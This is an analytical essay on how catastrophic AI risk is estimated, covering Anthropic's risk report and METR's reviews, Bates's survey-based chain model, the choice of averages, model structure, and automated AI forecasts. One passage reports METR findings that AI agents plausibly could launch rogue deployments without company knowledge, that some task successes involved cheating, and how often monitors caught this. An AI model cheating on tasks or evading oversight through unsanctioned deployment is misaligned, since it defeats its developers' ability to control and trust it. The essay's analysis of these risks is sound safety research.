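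Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It's hard to say how far METR disagreed. If both organisations estimated that research was 1.7 times as fast, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.2 to 2.4, the chance that it was at least twice as fast would be 22 per cent, assuming a lognormal distribution. Anthropic could then reasonably say that its models had probably not crossed the threshold, and METR could reasonably say that they plausibly had, even though both held the same estimate.

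Better access may help to settle such questions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. In October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Reviewers with that access could collect staff members' private probability estimates and publish a summary, even where the evidence had to stay secret.

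### Words or numbers

The best argument for giving probabilities in words is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A figure of 0.0003 would have hidden this uncertainty, much as the single figure for control-rod failure did in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. Much of the evidence is also qualitative. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes a six-month analysis that gathered information from hundreds of people, and it is not obvious how to turn those conversations into a probability.

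However, this argument applies to point estimates, not to ranges. Choosing "low" over "very low" already requires some idea of where one ends and the other begins. A developer could publish that boundary without gathering new evidence, for example by stating that "very low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and "low" means a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If staff could not agree on a category, the developer could report how many chose each one.

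Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of the ratings and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He and Anthropic may disagree about the danger, or only about what "medium" means, and defining the categories would make clear which.

People would quote the boundaries of defined categories as if someone had measured them, and a company whose estimate fell near a boundary would have a reason to bias it. But companies can also bias estimates given only in words, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

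METR's own Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, mixes the two approaches. It assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, one that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment and found that 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Monitors caught more than 80 per cent of the bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. The main conclusion, though, is verbal: agents in February and March "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start minimal rogue deployments.

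Stating the conclusion in words, even though the inputs are measured, reflects the limits of those measurements. A catch rate of 80 per cent in artificial scenarios does not establish the rate for real incidents, and 44 known incidents do not show how many remain unknown. But "plausibly" could mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and a company deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which.

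## A catastrophe estimate that depended on the structure of its model

Replacing "plausibly" with a number helps only if the calculation behind the number is sound. An analyst can treat the uncertainty in every input carefully and still get a misleading answer, because the answer also depends on how the analyst combines the inputs and summarises the result.

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 15 per cent, assuming that someone invents one. An AGI is roughly an AI system as capable as people at most intellectual work. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimated 1.6 per cent.

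### A chain of six steps

Bates, whose background is in health economics, searched online forums for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. All eleven models Bates found had the same structure. One was a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the other ten were reviews that put different numbers into his steps. Carlsmith's own numbers gave about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10 per cent.

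Bates adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each probability is conditional on AGI existing and the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
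| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

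The third step is there because the Future Fund was asking about AGI that escapes control, not AGI that someone misuses.

The result so far was close to the Future Fund's. Bates then borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when common estimates suggest many should exist. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher.

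The results are lopsided because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Six answers of 60 per cent multiply to about 5 per cent. If four answers are 60 per cent, one is 10 per cent and one is 100 per cent, the product is only 1.3 per cent.

### Why the headline was 1.6 per cent

The low headline figure came mainly from the choice of average. If the program draws each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

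E(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆) = E(*p*₁) × E(*p*₂) × … × E(*p*₆)

Here E is the mean. Random sampling therefore spreads the results out but cannot lower their mean. The mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65 per cent, and multiplying the mean answers for the six steps gives 9.74 per cent. The small difference probably comes from missing survey answers.

The 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each result into odds, multiplied the odds together, took the nth root for n results, and converted the answer back into a probability. This kind of average gives heavy weight to probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. The survey averages in the table are also geometric means of odds, but there the weighting mostly raised the averages, which is why their product of 18.7 per cent is above 9.74 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities together left many results close to zero, so the same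 kind of average lowered the final figure.

The arithmetic mean is the right summary for expected harm. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 per cent, but if 100 planets were in this position, we would expect 25 to have a catastrophe. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6 per cent also conflicts with its results if we read them as probabilities of being in different possible worlds. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is at least 50 per cent, that alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total cannot be 1.6 per cent.

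The choice of average also mattered for the prize. The Future Fund had given 3 per cent as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially. The geometric mean was below that figure and the mean was well above it.

Bates had a reasonable defence for using the geometric mean of odds, since it is a common way to combine forecasts from people with similar knowledge and the inputs were forecasts. Critics accepted the method for pooling people's answers, but not for deciding how to act on the resulting distribution. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought everyone was paying too much attention to single figures. The essay's main recommendation was to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, because each calls for a different strategy.

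That advice makes sense when there is something to find out. If houses wired by one electrician have a 50 per cent yearly chance of fire and all the others have a 1 per cent chance, an owner should check who did the wiring before buying insurance at the average price. But the survey asked for single probabilities, which don't distinguish between different reasons for the same answer. A respondent might say 50 per cent because the outcome really is like a coin toss, or because the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless and they can't tell which. The spread of the 5,000 results therefore mostly shows how much the 42 respondents disagreed, rather than the range of worlds we might live in.

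The figure was also sensitive to a few answers. When Bates removed the most extreme ones, the geometric mean rose to around 7 per cent. Keeping each respondent's six answers together, instead of mixing answers from different people, gave about 2.3 per cent. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" when answers to different steps were correlated.

### A chain or several separate routes

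The main criticism was of the model's structure. Every step in Carlsmith's chain must happen for a catastrophe to occur, so adding an uncertain step can only lower the total. People who don't know what to think about a step often answer close to 50 per cent, and some forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who answered 50 per cent six times would get 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. If the survey had instead listed six independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which was enough, the same answers would give 98.4 per cent. Neither figure is evidence about AI, because both come from combining six answers that only express ignorance. Sampling the answers more carefully would not reveal this problem.

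Bates replied that uncertainty about structure deserved its own essay, and that those who believed in several routes should publish a model with numbers. Bates considered "bias" the wrong word because the disagreement was over which model described the world. A model with several routes might still contain chains, and the results for each chain would still be lopsided. Bates also narrowed the essay's claims to catastrophes from out-of-control AGI, and suggested that a different structure might lower that risk, for instance if it made deliberate misuse more likely.

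The lack of a published alternative is weak evidence for the chain, because people who think catastrophe could happen in many overlapping ways will find it harder to write down a list of steps to multiply. It is still fair to ask critics for a model of their own. The essay also notes that the chain may be wrong to assume that only one AGI matters, since containing the first might not contain the next. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

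A smaller example shows how much structure can matter. Suppose a developer has three protections against losing control of a model, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of failing. The failures are independent. The analyst is 80 per cent confident that the protections back each other up, so that a catastrophe requires all three to fail. Otherwise, each guards against a different danger, and one failure is enough.

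| Chance of catastrophe | All three must fail | One failure is enough | Weighted 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Median | 1.5% | 68.5% | 2.5% |
| Mean | 2.7% | 65.7% | 15.3% |
| Highest | 12.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The first two columns use the same inputs, but their ranges don't overlap. An analyst who ran a million simulations with the first structure would never see a result above 12.5 per cent. Including both structures raises the mean to 15.3 per cent, and about 86 per cent of that comes from the structure the analyst thinks is less likely. Even a 5 per cent chance that one failure is enough would more than double the mean, from 2.7 to 5.9 per cent, but would barely change the median.

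The weights are difficult to choose. Jackson and colleagues describe how weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better in the past. There are no past AI catastrophes to score models against, so the 80 and 20 would have to come from judgement.

### Pathways nobody listed

Averaging over two model structures helps only if one of them is roughly right. Both may omit the way a catastrophe would happen, a problem Kaplan and Garrick recognised when they added a category for unlisted scenarios.

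Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria exist for deciding when a list of scenarios is complete enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has long-established catalogues of attacks, and loss of control has no historical cases to start from. Touzet and colleagues think an exhaustive list is hardly possible for a technology with so many uses, and advise analysts to concentrate on the scenarios that contribute most to the risk. This is a sensible way to choose what to fix first, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much risk is missing from the total.

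An analyst could estimate the risk from pathways missing from the list. If the listed pathways add up to a 1 per cent risk and cover 80 per cent of the total risk, that total is 1.25 per cent. If they cover only 20 per cent, it is 5 per cent. If the analyst considers the two cases equally likely, the mean is 3.1 per cent. This method states the assumption about coverage, whereas reporting 1 per cent assumes without saying so that the list is complete. But the coverage figures would be guesses about things the analyst has not thought of.

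Long (2026), a doctoral student who works among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long argues that applying the methods of safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems from agent foundations, a field that tries to work out in theory what agents are and how they behave. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks out of the argument, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for things nobody can control. Engineers then specify the conditions in which the system is supposed to be safe, and usually concentrate on intended use.

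The boundary is easier to draw around a reactor than around an AI agent that can write programs, instruct other agents and use accounts on outside computers. The conditions are also hard to specify. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the supposed simulation was connected to real systems, so a probability calculated for the intended conditions would not have applied.

Long's argument is a reason not to treat a calculated distribution as a complete account of what we don't know. The reactor engineers criticised in the Lewis review had published error ranges that were too narrow, even though they knew what a reactor was made of. Simple thresholds don't avoid this problem, because a capability test also assumes that someone has defined the system and its surroundings correctly.

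### Checking against events and experiments

The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues say AI risk modelling has no equivalent, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented.

A few years without a catastrophe also provide almost no evidence about the yearly risk. The probability of five such years is 95 per cent if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and 99.5 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still think them almost equally likely afterwards.

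Smaller incidents are also hard to use as a test, even though they happen more often. Jackson and colleagues found that sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident caused, and that public databases of software flaws seldom record whether attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, there are also fewer left to compare them with, and experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to find out how well attackers would do without it.

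Such experiments can test parts of a model. An analyst would write down the model's prediction for one step, run a trial, compare the result with the prediction, and only then use the result to update the model. Jackson and colleagues call this an underexplored direction. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, far fewer people succeeded than the organisers had planned for, with or without AI, so a risk model that used the planning figures would have greatly overestimated the success rates of both groups.

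### Checking the model and its experts

Analysts can also check whether a model behaves sensibly by changing its inputs or seeing whether the same inputs stay important when different experts supply the numbers. Bates did several such checks. Replacing the survey with Carlsmith's almost exact figures reproduced Carlsmith's result. Using only the experts' answers still gave a lopsided distribution, though the share of results below 3 per cent fell from about half to between 35 and 40 per cent. Merging the six steps into four barely changed the geometric mean.

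The essay passed these tests, but none of them addressed the main criticism, because the four-step version was still a chain in which every step had to happen. Bates also asked respondents to estimate the total directly, which allowed a comparison missing from SaferAI's cyber work. The direct estimate of 23.2 per cent was reasonably close to the product of the steps, 18.7 per cent, and Bates took this as a sign that the answers were consistent. But the direct estimate was also about 14 times the headline figure, which should have cast doubt on that figure.

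Building several models separately is a better test of structure. Agreement between them should raise confidence, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach, but for AI it is mostly still a proposal. Bates found only one structure in 2022, and the workshop paper compares the designs of SaferAI's approach and the Bayesian network without running both on the same scenario. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the teams had consulted the same experts or relied on the same benchmark.

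Calibration tests measure whether events a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. The simulated experts in Barrett and colleagues' study did well on a calibration test that used questions from a forecasting site. But Jackson and colleagues say it is still unknown whether even very good general forecasters can estimate how much a given AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

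### Automated forecasts of catastrophe

The largest recent attempt to forecast these risks uses AI models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, in September. Four leading models estimate the probability of various disasters, and the dashboard reports the median. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. The table compares the first forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June.

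| By the end of | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6 per cent, which implies a mean of 5.25 per cent, so the choice of average that mattered so much in 2022 makes little difference here. These figures can't be compared directly with the essay's 1.6 per cent, which was for permanent disempowerment, had no end date and assumed that someone invents AGI.

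The models also forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When each model assumed that this capability would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

The case for taking the forecasts seriously is that AI models have become good at forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. Models can also update hundreds of forecasts without fatigue, and they can forecast an outcome directly, without committing to a chain of steps.

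However, a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known. If there is no catastrophe by the end of 2030, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.47 per cent will both look very accurate. Jackson and colleagues note that benchmarks like ForecastBench have not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed, and more capable models might skew their answers. All four models in the first forecasts came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four unrelated forecasters. The dashboard helps track changes and spot disagreement with human experts, but it does not show whether the models or the experts are right.

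### Guarantees for the worst events

If nobody can check a small probability of catastrophe, a developer could try to rule the catastrophe out. Touzet and colleagues propose that AI developers give guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities for other risks.

In a deterministic analysis of a reactor, engineers might suppose that a cooling pipe breaks and that the worst single failure also disables part of the safety system. The plant passes if the core stays below a fixed temperature. Similarly, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical moment of take-off. The manufacturer can't avoid this requirement by showing that such failures are rare.

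This avoids arguments about whether a probability is one in a million or one in 10,000, but a guarantee covers only the accidents on the list. Analysts using deterministic methods had trouble anticipating the mix of equipment failures and human mistakes at Three Mile Island. Aviation regulators added systematic risk management to their fixed rules after finding that compliance with design standards did not prevent accidents caused by interactions among people, procedures and technology. Touzet and colleagues therefore want both approaches.

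The guarantees mostly don't exist yet for AI, because developers fit a model's billions of parameters to data and have no specification of the resulting logic.

Guarantees about a model's surroundings are easier to give than guarantees about its behaviour. A developer can be sure that a computer with no network connection will not send anything over the internet, whatever the model on it does. But someone still has to check that the connection is absent, and the risk model should include the probability that they make a mistake.
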